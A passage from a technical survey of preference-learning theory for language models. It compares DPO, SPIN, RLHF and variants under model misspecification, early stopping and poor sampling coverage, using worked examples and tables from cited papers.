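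This suggests that fresh samples could help, and they do in this example. Suppose each round draws its pairs from the current policy, keeps the uniform reference and minimizes the loss exactly. By a calculation not in the paper, θ then goes from 0 to −0.43, −0.63 and −0.74 over the first three rounds and approaches −0.87, where the expected reward is 1.36. If the run starts from the bad policy at θ = 0.40, one round brings θ to −0.25. Misspecification causes this drift without any sampling noise, and here the drift improves the policy.

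### What SPIN converges to

SPIN learns from demonstrations instead of comparisons, so misspecification affects it differently. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of SPIN that uses a linear loss and always samples from the current model. The paper proves that this version's expected gradient equals the gradient of supervised fine-tuning for any model class. The generated responses contribute nothing to the gradient on average, because a policy's probabilities always sum to one.

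A similar argument applies to the original logistic loss at the start of each round, when every margin is zero and every pair has the same weight. The expected gradient is then λ/2 times the supervised fine-tuning gradient, so SPIN can only have a fixed point where the supervised gradient is also zero. When the model can't express the demonstration distribution, SPIN therefore has no better target than supervised fine-tuning, and a better target can't explain its higher scores.

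The shared target is the policy that gives the demonstrations the highest average log-probability, which need not be the policy that earns the most reward. If the demonstrations come from the unrestricted target in the table, the one-parameter policy that fits them best has θ = −0.68 and an expected reward of 1.28, compared with 1.42 for the best policy in the class. The imitating policy puts more probability on response 1 than the best policy does, because 24% of the demonstrations are response 1.

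### When a separate reward model helps

Two-stage reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a separate reward model, which DPO does not, then searches for the best policy under the learned reward and the KL penalty. In the three-response example, an accurate reward model would assign rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the search would end at θ = −1.0. The counts don't affect the result because the reward model fits every pair. The expected reward also can't fall below its starting value, because the starting policy is one of the candidates and has no KL penalty.

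This advantage depends on the reward model being more expressive than the policy's implicit rewards. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out which method scores best on true reward minus the KL penalty in each case, given unlimited data and exact optimization. In online DPO, the pairs come from the current policy.

| Reward class contains the true reward? | Policy class contains the best policy? | Result |
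|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both find the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good as DPO, and sometimes strictly better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good as RLHF, and sometimes strictly better |
| No | No, and both classes express the same rewards | RLHF and DPO tie, but online DPO can beat both |
| No | No, and one class is more expressive | Either can win |

Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF can be strictly better than DPO using a policy that again has to rank response 3 midway between the other two, but with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Comparisons of 1 with 3 push θ up, and equally frequent comparisons of 2 with 3 push it down. DPO therefore stays at the uniform policy for every β, with an expected reward of 0.67. RLHF can favor either good response, and with β = 0.1 it puts more than 99.9% of the probability on one of them.

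In the example for the third row, the policy is now unrestricted, but the reward model must give response 3 a reward midway between those of the other two. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward, so RLHF leaves the policy unchanged, while DPO reaches the target.

Shi and colleagues also prove that online DPO can fall short of RLHF when the policy class is too weak, even with PILAF, a sampling scheme designed to bring the DPO gradient close to that of the true objective. In the tied example, an exact learner running online DPO with ordinary sampling and unlimited samples stays at the uniform policy if it starts exactly there. At β = 0.1, this balance is unstable. A calculation not in the paper shows that a slight lean toward one good response roughly triples in each of the first rounds, and the policy ends up where RLHF does. Sampling noise would provide that lean, so a learner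 with finite samples would not stay stuck.

The tie between RLHF and DPO under matched classes matters for interpreting experiments. Swamy and colleagues prove a version of it without a reference policy, and their proof does not require the classes to contain the truth. Developers often build the reward model from the same network as the policy, replacing the final layer with one that outputs a single number. If this gave exactly the same class of rewards, misspecification alone could not explain why RLHF often beats DPO in practice. The classes are similar but not identical, so the theorem doesn't rule out misspecification as the explanation. Swamy and colleagues favor a different explanation, that a simple reward is easier to learn from limited data than the complicated policy that maximizes it, even when one network could represent both.

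#### Why the policy may be harder to express

A reward model only has to score finished responses. A policy chooses one token at a time, so it also has to account for how each choice affects the rest of the response. Shi and colleagues write the target's value for an unfinished response as

q(token) = β · ln E[ exp( q(next token) / β ) ]

The average is over the reference policy's choices for the next token. For the last token, q is the reward itself.

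Suppose a response has two tokens and earns a reward of 1 if the second is good and 0 otherwise. The reference policy chooses a good second token 90% of the time after the first token A, but only 10% of the time after B. With β = 1, the target policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A against B by (0.9e + 0.1)/(0.1e + 0.9), or about 2.2. The reward depends only on the second token, but the trained policy also has to learn how likely the reference policy is to choose a good second token after each first token. A policy is therefore more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size.

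#### A test with GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. They used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy class by freezing the first half of the network's blocks, and the reward class by training only the last block and the output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward model was weak. It also did worse when both were weak, which is consistent with the theory.

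Freezing blocks reduces the number of policies a model can express, but it also changes how training proceeds, so these results don't isolate the effect of misspecification. In another of their experiments, every block was trainable and the reward model was perfect, so the theory predicts a tie. RLHF still began to outperform online DPO as they scaled the rewards from 0.4 to 4. They attribute this to online DPO's loss, which approximates the true objective less well when reward differences are large. A gap between the two methods therefore doesn't by itself show that the policy class is too weak.

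### Error bounds with an approximation term

Some theorems allow for misspecification by adding an error term that remains after the sampling error has vanished. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, do this for rewards that are linear in a set of features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear up to normalization. They assume that the best linear reward is within ε of the true reward on every response. Apart from sampling error and the cost of the KL penalty, their bounds on the loss of expected reward contain these terms:

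RLHF: 2ε

DPO: the smaller of 2ε and a constant times β · KL(π_fit ‖ π_target)

Here π_fit is the best policy in the class and π_target is the best policy overall. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the bound for RLHF never falls below 0.10, even with unlimited data. For DPO, developers can lower β as the dataset grows, and the extra term disappears as long as the KL divergence stays bounded.

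Nika and colleagues assume that the policy class contains the best regularized policy, so their result does not show a general advantage for DPO. It belongs in the third row of the table above, where DPO should win. That assumption fails in the tied example with rewards 1, 1 and 0, where DPO's expected reward stays one third below the maximum for every β and any amount of data.

Shi and colleagues give a bound that doesn't need this assumption. DPO's shortfall, including the KL penalty, is at most the largest error in the difference between any two implicit rewards. In the example with 50 comparisons of responses 1 and 3, the implicit reward for response 2 is 0.4 lower than for response 3, when it should be 2 higher. The bound is therefore 2.4, while the actual shortfall from the unrestricted target is 0.46. The bound would be much looser for a language model, because it depends on the worst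 pair among all possible responses, including pairs the policy would almost never produce.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with an unknown increasing function from reward differences to win rates, but its convergence theorems still assume realizability, meaning that the policy class contains the target. Without that assumption, Kallus notes, the policy that best fits the preferences may not be the one closest to the target.

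### AuxDPO: extra freedom during training

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix, AuxDPO, that aims to reach the RLHF solution without training a separate reward model. It adds an adjustable correction to the implicit reward of every training response, so that the loss can fit preferences the policy can't express, and discards the corrections after training. To keep the corrections from fitting all the preferences by themselves, AuxDPO allows only those that would leave RLHF's best policy unchanged, at least when the policy stays close to the reference.

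In the three-response example, the allowed corrections can only raise or lower responses 1 and 2 together relative to response 3, so they can fit the comparisons with response 3 but can't change the difference between responses 1 and 2, which should be −1. That difference has to come from the policy, so 2βθ = −1. With β = 1, θ is −0.5 regardless of the counts, and the expected reward is 1.20.

This avoids the reversal but stops well short of the best policy in the class, at θ = −1.0, because the rule for allowed corrections treats the policy as linear around the starting point. That approximation is accurate when β is large and the policy barely moves, so the guarantee for AuxDPO requires a sufficiently large β.

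#### Results on language models

Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with ten options each. They also trained it on part of MMLU-Pro and tested it on the rest. DPOP is a variant of DPO that penalizes any fall in the chosen response's probability.

| Method | Accuracy after training on UltraFeedback | Accuracy after training on MMLU-Pro |
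|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.37% | 25.37% |
| DPO | 27.06% | 46.60% |
| IPO | 31.73% | 47.17% |
| DPOP | 32.64% | 48.25% |
| AuxDPO | 39.26% | 51.95% |

AuxDPO's 12-point lead over DPO after training on other data does not isolate the effect of misspecification. IPO and DPOP use the same policy class as DPO and add no corrections, yet they close about 40% to 45% of that gap, so the choice of loss matters a lot even when the misspecification remains. Some of the improvement may also come from learning to answer in the expected form, since the starting model scored near chance, at 10.4% in chemistry and 10.2% in engineering. The comparison did not include RLHF, so the results don't show whether AuxDPO reaches the policy it is meant to approximate.

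The implementation also departs from the theory. With billions of parameters and a small batch, usually only corrections of zero satisfy the constraint exactly, so the implementation replaces the constraint with a penalty and keeps the corrections away from zero. The nonzero corrections might help simply by making the loss less sensitive to individual labels.

One result counts against that explanation. With the chosen penalty, AuxDPO improved the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by 45.8% relative to the starting model. When the penalty was one hundredth as strong, the improvement fell to 39.3%, about the same as DPO's 39.6%. The benefit seems to depend on restricting the corrections roughly as the theory prescribes, not just on having them.

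### Can a large network express the target?

In the talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan (2025) describes DPO as sound for infinitely expressive models but prone to failure in real language models, because they have a finite number of parameters. Even billions of parameters may be too few, depending on what the network has to express.

The reply is probably right about the training pairs. The UltraFeedback data contain about 340,000 comparisons, or 680,000 responses, and Llama-3.1-8B has about 12,000 parameters per response. If the gradients of the responses' log-probabilities are linearly independent, a small change in the parameters can produce any set of sufficiently small changes in their implicit rewards. DPO can then improve the fit to one pair without worsening the fit to another. The conflict in the three-response example arises because a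 single parameter has to fit three comparisons.

A network can fit the training pairs and still be unable to express the target on every prompt. No network can express every policy, but developers only need the reference policy tilted toward a particular reward. That reward may depend on a few features that the network already represents. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that an effective reward model can rely on only about 4% to 8% of a frozen network's features. But the policy also has to predict how responses will continue, so it may be complex even when the reward is simple. Having finitely many parameters makes misspecification possible, but the size of the misspecification depends on the reward.

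Training also has to be able to reach the target from the reference model. An implicit reward difference of 2 requires a change of 0.2 in the log-ratio when β is 10, but a change of 20 when β is 0.1. For small changes, the network behaves almost linearly and can only combine features it already has. A larger change may let it learn new features, so a target that looks unreachable near the reference may still be expressible. The linear analysis behind AuxDPO doesn't cover these larger changes. Low-rank fine-tuning, such as LoRA, further restricts the changes the network can make.

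#### Evidence from model size and restricted training

If misspecification causes DPO's failures, AuxDPO should help less as models get larger. The table shows AuxDPO's lead over DPO in experiments by Gopalan and colleagues, who measure accuracy by whether a model assigns a higher probability to the better of two answers. They report each method's improvement as a percentage of the starting model's accuracy, and the lead is AuxDPO's percentage minus DPO's.

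| Test | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, trained on the same dataset | 8.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, trained on UltraFeedback | 10.9 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| RewardBench 2, trained on the same dataset | 10.2 | 9.2 | 10.7 |
| RewardBench 2, trained on UltraFeedback | 26.5 | 29.2 | 18.1 |

The lead is smaller for the 8B model than for the 0.6B model in three of the four tests, as expected under misspecification. But it barely changes between 1B and 8B on MMLU-Pro, and grows slightly in one of the RewardBench 2 tests. The smallest model also comes from a different family, so size is not the only difference.

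Restricting which parameters can change gives a more direct comparison, because the starting model stays the same. Gopalan and colleagues trained the last 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the network's blocks, with 20 random seeds for each setting. Accuracy generally rose with the share of trainable blocks, with smaller gains beyond 75%. AuxDPO beat DPO by a wide margin both when they trained only the last block and when they added rank-4 LoRA matrices to that block alone. These results are the best evidence here that limited expressiveness harms DPO in a real network, although restricting the parameters also changes the path that training takes.

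A control experiment with a target the network is known to be able to express would separate the two effects. Researchers could take a second checkpoint of the same network as the target, use its log-ratio to the reference as the true reward, and generate preferences from that reward. If DPO failed on those preferences, misspecification could not be the cause. They could then repeat the experiment with some blocks frozen, so that the network may no longer be able to match the second checkpoint. This would let them measure how much worse DPO becomes relative to RLHF with the same frozen blocks and an exact reward.

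## Training that stops short of the minimum

Misspecification limits how good the minimum of the loss can be. The proofs also assume that training reaches that minimum in every round, but the logistic loss used by DPO and SPIN usually has no minimum on a finite dataset.

### A loss that never stops falling

In the earlier example, a prompt has two responses, the reference policy gives A a probability of 20%, β is 1, and the judge prefers A to B 75% of the time. Suppose the dataset compares the two responses once, and A wins. The training loss is then −ln σ(m), where m is A's margin over B. Every increase in m lowers this loss, and no finite m brings it to zero.

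| Margin | Training loss | Population loss | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 20% |
| 1.1 | 0.288 | 0.562 | 43% |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.799 | 83% |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 2.500 | 99.98% |

The population loss is lowest at a margin of 1.1, as before. Beyond a margin of about 2.4, the trained policy has a higher population loss than the untrained one, although its training loss keeps improving. A quarter of the time, the single label goes to B instead. Averaged over both possible labels, the population loss is lowest when training stops at a margin of only 0.51 in favor of whichever response won.

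More labels for the same pair would fix this. If A won three comparisons and lost one, the training loss would also have its minimum at 1.1. But Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that preference datasets often have just one label per pair. They prove that if each response appears in only one pair and has its own parameter, minimizing the DPO loss drives every margin to infinity. This holds for any β, though the choice of β can slow the growth.

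The result only weakly constrains where the probability ends up, because the loss approaches its lower limit as long as the rejected responses' probabilities fall to zero fast enough relative to those of the chosen ones. Likelihood displacement can therefore become extreme, with nearly all the probability on responses that never appear in the data.

For a self-play theorem, this means that the minimizer that defines the next policy may not exist when the data are finite. SPIN has this problem in every round, because the demonstration is the preferred response in every comparison. The squared losses of IPO, SPPO and SPIF avoid the problem by giving each margin or log-ratio a finite target, although a model can still fit those targets too closely.

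### Why stopping early helps

*Early stopping* means ending training before the loss has finished falling. It violates exact minimization, but it also keeps the margins finite.

The best theory of this effect concerns logistic regression. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows that DPO becomes logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features when the policy's log-ratio to the reference is linear in its parameters, up to normalization. The DPO margin is then β times a weighted sum of those differences. A large network behaves roughly this way while it stays close to the reference.

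*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies models with more parameters than examples. It assumes that the labels are noisy and that the model class contains the true model. With a well-chosen stopping time, the population loss approaches its minimum as the dataset grows. If gradient descent instead continues indefinitely, the parameters and the population loss both grow without limit. In a simulation with 2,000 parameters and 1,000 examples, the population loss and the rate of wrong predictions were both low at a suitable stopping point, and both rose once the model fit every training label.

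A model trained too long is badly *calibrated*, meaning its predicted probabilities don't match the true ones. An ordinary classifier can be overconfident and still choose the right category. But in DPO the margins determine the policy's probabilities, so overconfidence changes how often the model gives each response.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) gives a more favorable result for growing margins. Minimizing the DPO loss gives the correct ranking if the dataset is finite, every label is certain and consistent with the others, and the model is flexible enough to make all the margins as large as necessary. Real labels, however, contain disagreements and mistakes. A correct ranking is also a weaker goal than the target policy, which specifies how much more likely one response should be than another as well as which should rank higher.

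Early stopping isn't a complete solution either. The stopping time in the theorem of Wu, Bartlett and colleagues depends on the true parameters, which a developer doesn't know. Different pairs can also need different stopping times. Fisch and colleagues show this with a model that scores a response by adding up one number per word, ignoring word order. Suppose such a model has a vocabulary of four words (the, cat, dog, sat), always writes three-word responses, and starts with all 64 equally likely. Training it to prefer "the cat sat" to "the dog sat" raises the score of "cat" and lowers that of "dog" by the same amount. The table was calculated for this example with β = 1.

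| Score change | DPO loss | "the cat sat" | "the dog sat" | "cat cat cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 0.69 | 0.223 | 2.2% | 0.55% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.86% | 0.016% | 47% |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.004% | almost 0 | 96% |

The preferred response becomes more likely at first, peaks at 2.2%, and then nearly disappears. Stopping training at the peak preserves it, although "cat cat cat" is already four times as likely. Fisch and colleagues find that the decline is faster when the two responses are similar. Stopping early enough to protect pairs of similar responses may therefore leave the model undertrained on pairs that differ more.

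One proposed solution is to change the loss so that it has a finite minimum. One version adds a penalty for departing from the reference. Another trains the policy to match the score differences of a separate reward model, which are always finite. In training on summaries with a misleading preference for short responses, matching the reward model gave better results than DPO. On a dataset without such a bias, the best of these methods beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. A run of limited length never gets close to infinite margins, so this small difference doesn't show that they are harmless.

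### The penalty also sets the stopping point

In the theory, a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference. But β also multiplies the gradient of the DPO loss, so a smaller β can make training stop sooner. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, models this by assuming that training on a pair effectively ends when its gradient falls below a tolerance τ. The tolerance stands for noise, the declining learning rate and the limited length of the run. Let Δ be how far training has raised the log-ratio between the chosen and rejected responses. Training then stops at

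Δ = (1/β) · ln( β/τ − 1 ), if β > 2τ

For any smaller β, the gradient is below the tolerance from the start, so the policy stays at the reference.

Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, with plain gradient descent and estimated τ at about 0.0006. For that value, the formula predicts almost no movement below β = 0.0012 and the most movement near 0.0028. The measurements roughly followed this pattern. The policy barely moved at β = 0.001 and below, while its KL divergence from the reference reached 0.83 per token at β = 0.002, compared with 0.54 at β = 0.01. An exact learner's Δ would be five times as large at 0.002 as at 0.01, whereas the stopping formula predicts that it would be only about 50% larger.

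This may also help explain why SPIN remained usable at λ = 0.1 even though its exact steps overshoot, because the initial gradient there is a tenth as large as at λ = 1. The explanation is less convincing for adaptive optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale the gradient and partly cancel the effect.

### When optimization matters more than the objective

Stopping short of the minimum can also do harm. The clearest evidence comes from *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025), which compared the results of training with what the exact solutions should achieve. The experiments used Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and two preference datasets, OpenAssistant and Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness data (HH).

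To remove uncertainty about the true preferences, they trained another copy of Pythia-2.8B as a judge and treated its preferences as the truth. This judge, the oracle, relabeled the training data and later measured how often each trained model beat the starting model. It agreed with the original human labels only 68.8% of the time, but that doesn't affect this test, because the models were both trained and scored on the oracle's preferences.

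#### The predicted win rates

Supervised fine-tuning on the winning responses is predicted to give a win rate over the starting model of 50% plus twice the variance of the responses' average win rates. This comes to about 67% if the judge always picks the better response and the model produces many responses of different quality. The target win rate for RLHF can be much higher, because its target policy with a small β should win most comparisons.

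Supervised fine-tuning and DPO with a strong KL penalty came close to their predicted win rates. DPO with a weak penalty fell short, and RLHF fell well short. At β = 0.001, RLHF won only 62% of comparisons on OpenAssistant and 70% on HH.

An inaccurate reward model could have caused this, so Zhang and Ranganath replaced it with the oracle itself. The table shows the resulting win rates over the starting model.

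| Dataset | Source of rewards | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | Learned reward model | 70.5% | 63.9% | 69.4% | 54.6% |
| HH | Oracle judge | 42.0% | 55.1% | 50.3% | 48.6% |
| OpenAssistant | Learned reward model | 62.1% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 58.5% |
| OpenAssistant | Oracle judge | 49.6% | 44.3% | 53.7% | 46.2% |

Using the oracle, a perfect judge, made the results worse in every column, possibly in part because of noise. The oracle version scores each response against a newly sampled response from the starting model, while the reward-model version omits this comparison. Adding the comparison to the reward-model version makes the gradient noisier without changing the exact solution. Even with this addition, the learned reward model did better than the oracle in seven of the eight settings.

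On HH at β = 0.001, leaving out the comparison raised the win rate from 51.8% to 70.5%. Both versions have the same exact solution, so a theorem about exact minimizers predicts no difference between them. But on OpenAssistant at β = 0.1, the noisier version with the comparison did better, 73.1% to 66.7%, so less noise did not always help.

#### What predicted success

Zhang and Ranganath then trained models with PPO in 72 settings, varying three choices. The objective was the win rate, its logarithm or its log-odds. The preferences came from the oracle, a learned judge or a learned reward model. The penalty β took the four values in the table.

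No choice was consistently best. The published win rates average 53.6% with the oracle, 58.0% with the learned judge and 57.6% with the reward model. In 19 of the 72 settings, the trained model lost to the starting model more often than it won. One of these runs maximized the oracle's win rate directly, with β = 1 on HH, and ended at 45.1%. An exact solution can't fall below 50% on its training prompts, because keeping the starting policy already gives 50% with no penalty.

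The final training loss predicted the win rate on test prompts much better than the source of the preferences, β or the choice of objective did. A rank correlation test gave p = 8.27×10^−5 for the training loss, compared with 0.968 for the source of the preferences and 0.133 for β. Comparisons between the three objectives gave p-values from 0.54 to 0.87. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that the success of optimization matters more than the choice of target.

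The correlation alone doesn't establish that conclusion, because the training objective is a form of win rate and some relationship between loss and win rate is built in. The rank test also tests for a steady rise or fall in win rate as β increases, but the average goes from 56.5% at β = 0.001 to 56.2%, 59.8% and 53.1%, so a mid-range β could affect win rate without producing a significant result. The runs that share an exact solution but end with different win rates are better evidence that optimization matters.

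The experiment also used only one small model and one reinforcement-learning algorithm, and measured each win rate on only 100 prompts. With 100 independent yes-or-no comparisons, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points. A larger model or a better-tuned algorithm might come much closer to its target, but some of the shortfall may have arisen because the model rarely sampled the best responses, which a better optimizer alone would not fix.

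### A lower loss can mean a lower win rate

The DPO loss measures how well the policy's margins predict the judge's choices, while the win rate measures how good the policy's responses are. Under the usual assumptions, the policy that minimizes the loss also maximizes the win rate, apart from the effect of the KL penalty. Before training reaches that minimum, however, lowering the loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate, so better optimization may not help.

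Zhang and Ranganath give an example with three responses. The judge prefers a to b 90% of the time and b to c 60% of the time, and its preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The starting policy gives them 10%, 50% and 40%. With β = 1, they compare two policies that training might reach:

| Policy | a | b | c | DPO loss | Win rate | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 7% | 33% | 0.59 | 69% | 0.87 |
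| Second | 56% | 43% | 1% | 0.64 | 71% | 0.86 |

The first policy has the lower loss, but it wins less often and is further from the starting policy. A trade between win rate and KL penalty therefore can't explain its lower loss. Outdated data can't explain it either, because the calculation samples one response in each pair from the policy being evaluated. The differences are small here, but moving from the second policy to the first would lower the DPO loss while making the model slightly worse in both respects.

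With a fixed dataset the mismatch can be larger, because the loss doesn't measure probability that moves to responses outside the data. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports that DPO-style methods reached their best win rate on a summarization task after training on only 30% to 40% of the data, then declined. The same reward model labeled the data and scored the results, so a difference between judges can't explain the decline. Repeated examples can't explain it either, because the decline began during the first pass over the data. A mismatch between the loss and the win rate is a more likely cause.

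The loss on held-out comparisons therefore doesn't reliably show when to stop. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), the checkpoint with the lowest held-out DPO loss did not have the highest win rate, and higher losses often came with better win rates. The paper goes too far in concluding that early stopping can't solve the problem because developers can't monitor the win rate during training. They can sample responses from each checkpoint and have a judge compare them, as Zhang and Ranganath recommend, though this takes more work than computing a loss and is only as reliable as the judge.

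### Can a bad reference policy trap training?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO can stall before it learns to prefer the right response. Let δ be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The target policy has

δ_target = δ_ref + (reward difference) / β

The target therefore favors the preferred response only if δ_ref is greater than −(reward difference)/β. They say DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if this inequality holds. When it doesn't, they argue, training can enter a region where δ is higher than in the reference model but still negative. The loss has fallen there, but the model still prefers the rejected response, and the weakening gradient makes the region hard to leave.

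Suppose the reference makes the preferred response 1,000 times less likely than the rejected one, so δ_ref is −6.9, and the judge picks the preferred response 75% of the time. At β = 0.1, the target has δ = 4.1, so it ranks the two responses correctly. At β = 1, the target has δ = −5.8, so the preferred response is still about 333 times less likely than the rejected one.

But RLHF has this target too, and the formula that links the two methods is valid whether δ_target is positive or negative. When the condition fails, the KL penalty outweighs the judge's preference, but the two methods still have the same exact solution. The "conditional equivalence" is therefore better understood as a condition for the shared target to rank the responses correctly.

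At the start of training, every pair has a weight of one half, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* and Kruzhilov both show, so a bad reference doesn't weaken the first step. Yang and colleagues' claim that the gradient is small when the reference strongly disfavors the preferred response therefore also needs correction. With a bad reference, the margin must grow further before the ranking changes, and the weight shrinks as the margin grows.

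How much this slows training depends on β. Suppose the dataset in the example contains one label for the pair, and consider only the margin under small gradient steps. At β = 0.1, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.33 by the time the two responses are equally likely, which takes about 1.2 times as long as it would at the initial speed. At β = 1, the weight falls to 0.001, and reaching that point takes about 73 times as long. A real run could easily end before then. Training isn't permanently trapped, though, because a single label keeps pushing the margin up without limit. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a similar problem as "premature satisfaction", which fits a slowdown better than a permanent trap.

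#### Constrained Preference Optimization

Yang and colleagues' remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a reward for a positive δ to the RLHF objective. In the DPO loss, this amounts to subtracting an extra amount from each margin:

γ · [ 1/π_ref(chosen) + 1/π_ref(rejected) ]

The policy then needs a larger lead before the gradient weakens. With a large enough γ, the optimal policy provably ranks every labeled pair correctly. The formula is hard to apply literally to long responses because their probabilities are so small that the reciprocals are enormous. A second version, E-CPOC, avoids reciprocals by calculating the extra amount from how far δ_ref falls below a required lead.

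Both versions change the target of training as well as its speed. Even if the judge prefers a response only 51% of the time, or the label is wrong, the constraint pushes the policy to rank the labeled winner first. That could be harmful when the label is wrong and the reference policy ranks the responses correctly.

In experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO had a win rate of 32.6% on Arena-Hard, compared with 28.9% for DPO, and a length-adjusted win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1%. These improvements are consistent with the proposed mechanism, but a larger required margin could also help on pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly. A more direct test would measure how many incorrectly ranked pairs each method reverses and how the gradient weights change on those pairs.

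### Telling harmful stops from useful ones

Stopping short of the minimum is harmful when optimizing the objective further would improve the model, as in many of Zhang and Ranganath's RLHF runs. It is useful when further optimization would mostly fit chance features of a finite dataset, as in the single-label example. The training loss can be far from its lower limit in both cases, so the loss alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

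An experimenter could take a stopped model and continue training two copies. One would keep using the old comparisons, while the other would use new comparisons of the same kind, labeled by the same judge and never repeated. The experimenter would then measure both copies' win rates on held-out prompts:

| Old comparisons | New comparisons | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate rises | Win rate rises | The original run stopped too soon |
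| Win rate falls | Win rate rises or stays level | Stopping prevented overfitting |
| Win rate falls | Win rate falls | The loss and the win rate disagree |
| No change | No change | The optimizer is stuck, or the model is near its target |

The experimenter could separate the two explanations in the last row by trying other random seeds, a different learning rate or larger batches. If any of these lowers the loss on new comparisons and raises the win rate, the optimizer was stuck. If the judge is known, the experimenter can also compare the measured win rate with the one predicted for the exact solution, as in Zhang and Ranganath's experiment.

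All these comparisons should keep β fixed. The DPO loss depends on β and the log-ratio only through their product, so runs with different values of β can have similar losses but end at different distances from the reference model. Kruzhilov found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergences from the reference differed several-fold. Someone who looked only at the curves would conclude that those runs had stopped at the same place.

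## Responses the model almost never samples

A better optimizer can't help a model learn a good response that never appears in the training data. The full-support assumption is meant to rule this out, but language models satisfy it only in a formal sense. Suppose the best response to a prompt has a probability of 0.0001. A batch of 64 samples misses it about 99.4% of the time, and it takes about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With ordinary batch sizes, the model learns almost as if the response had zero probability.

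### Measuring coverage

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure a policy's coverage by

C(π) = average over prompts of 1 / π(best responses | x)

For one prompt, this is the expected number of samples until a best response appears, so a lower value means better coverage. In the example it is 10,000. A few hard prompts can dominate the average. If the best response has probability 0.5 on 99% of prompts and 0.0001 on the other 1%, C is about 102.

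*Best-of-N* sampling draws N responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It misses the best responses on at most C/N of prompts, so the number of samples needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to C. With the mixture of prompts above, best-of-64 fails on about 1% of prompts, nearly all of them hard ones. Reducing failures to 0.1% takes about 23,000 samples per prompt, though the general bound guarantees this rate only with 102,000.

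Best-of-N samples from the starting model, so its coverage stays fixed. Self-play and reinforcement learning sample from the policy being trained, so their coverage can improve or worsen during training.

### How training can destroy coverage

REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method behind PPO and GRPO, two algorithms that developers often use on language models. In a table with exact gradients and no KL penalty, each step changes the score of a response y by

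step size · π(y) · ( r(y) − average reward )

The factor π(y) makes the scores of common responses move faster than those of rare ones. Huang, Jiang and colleagues build an example around this effect. The best response has a reward of 1, a second has a reward of 1 − 3ε, and about 1/ε others have a reward of 0. The starting model gives the best response a probability of 1/6 and the second-best 1/3, and splits the remaining 1/2 among the others. Its coverage is therefore 6, which is good.

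The table follows this example for ε = 0.001 with small steps. The calculation is not in the paper.

| Best response | Second-best | All others | Expected reward | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 0.50 | 6 |
| 14.3% | 57.1% | 28.6% | 0.71 | 7 |
| 7.9% | 78.9% | 13.2% | 0.87 | 13 |
| 1.2% | 97.0% | 1.8% | 0.98 | 85 |

Expected reward rises throughout, even as the probability of the best response falls almost to zero. The second-best response starts out twice as likely as the best one, so its score rises about twice as fast. By the last row, the best response is rare and only slightly better than average, so its score barely changes.

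Their Theorem 2.1 makes this precise for any ε up to 1/64. To get within ε of the maximum reward and stay there, REINFORCE must first pass through a policy whose coverage is roughly e^(1/(4√ε)), and the number of steps is at least proportional to that coverage. The result holds with or without a KL penalty toward the starting model. A strong penalty would preserve coverage but keep the policy too far from the maximum. A penalty weak enough to allow the maximum pulls the policy back noticeably only after coverage has collapsed. The result does not depend on misspecification, sampling noise or shared parameters, though misspecification can ruin training even when coverage is good.

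The theorem shows more about losing the best response than about losing reward. With the constants from the full proof and the largest learning rate it allows, the lower bound is less than one step at ε = 0.01, about 680 steps at 0.001, and 57 billion at 0.0001. But at ε = 0.0001, a policy that always gives the second-best response is within 0.0003 of the maximum reward.

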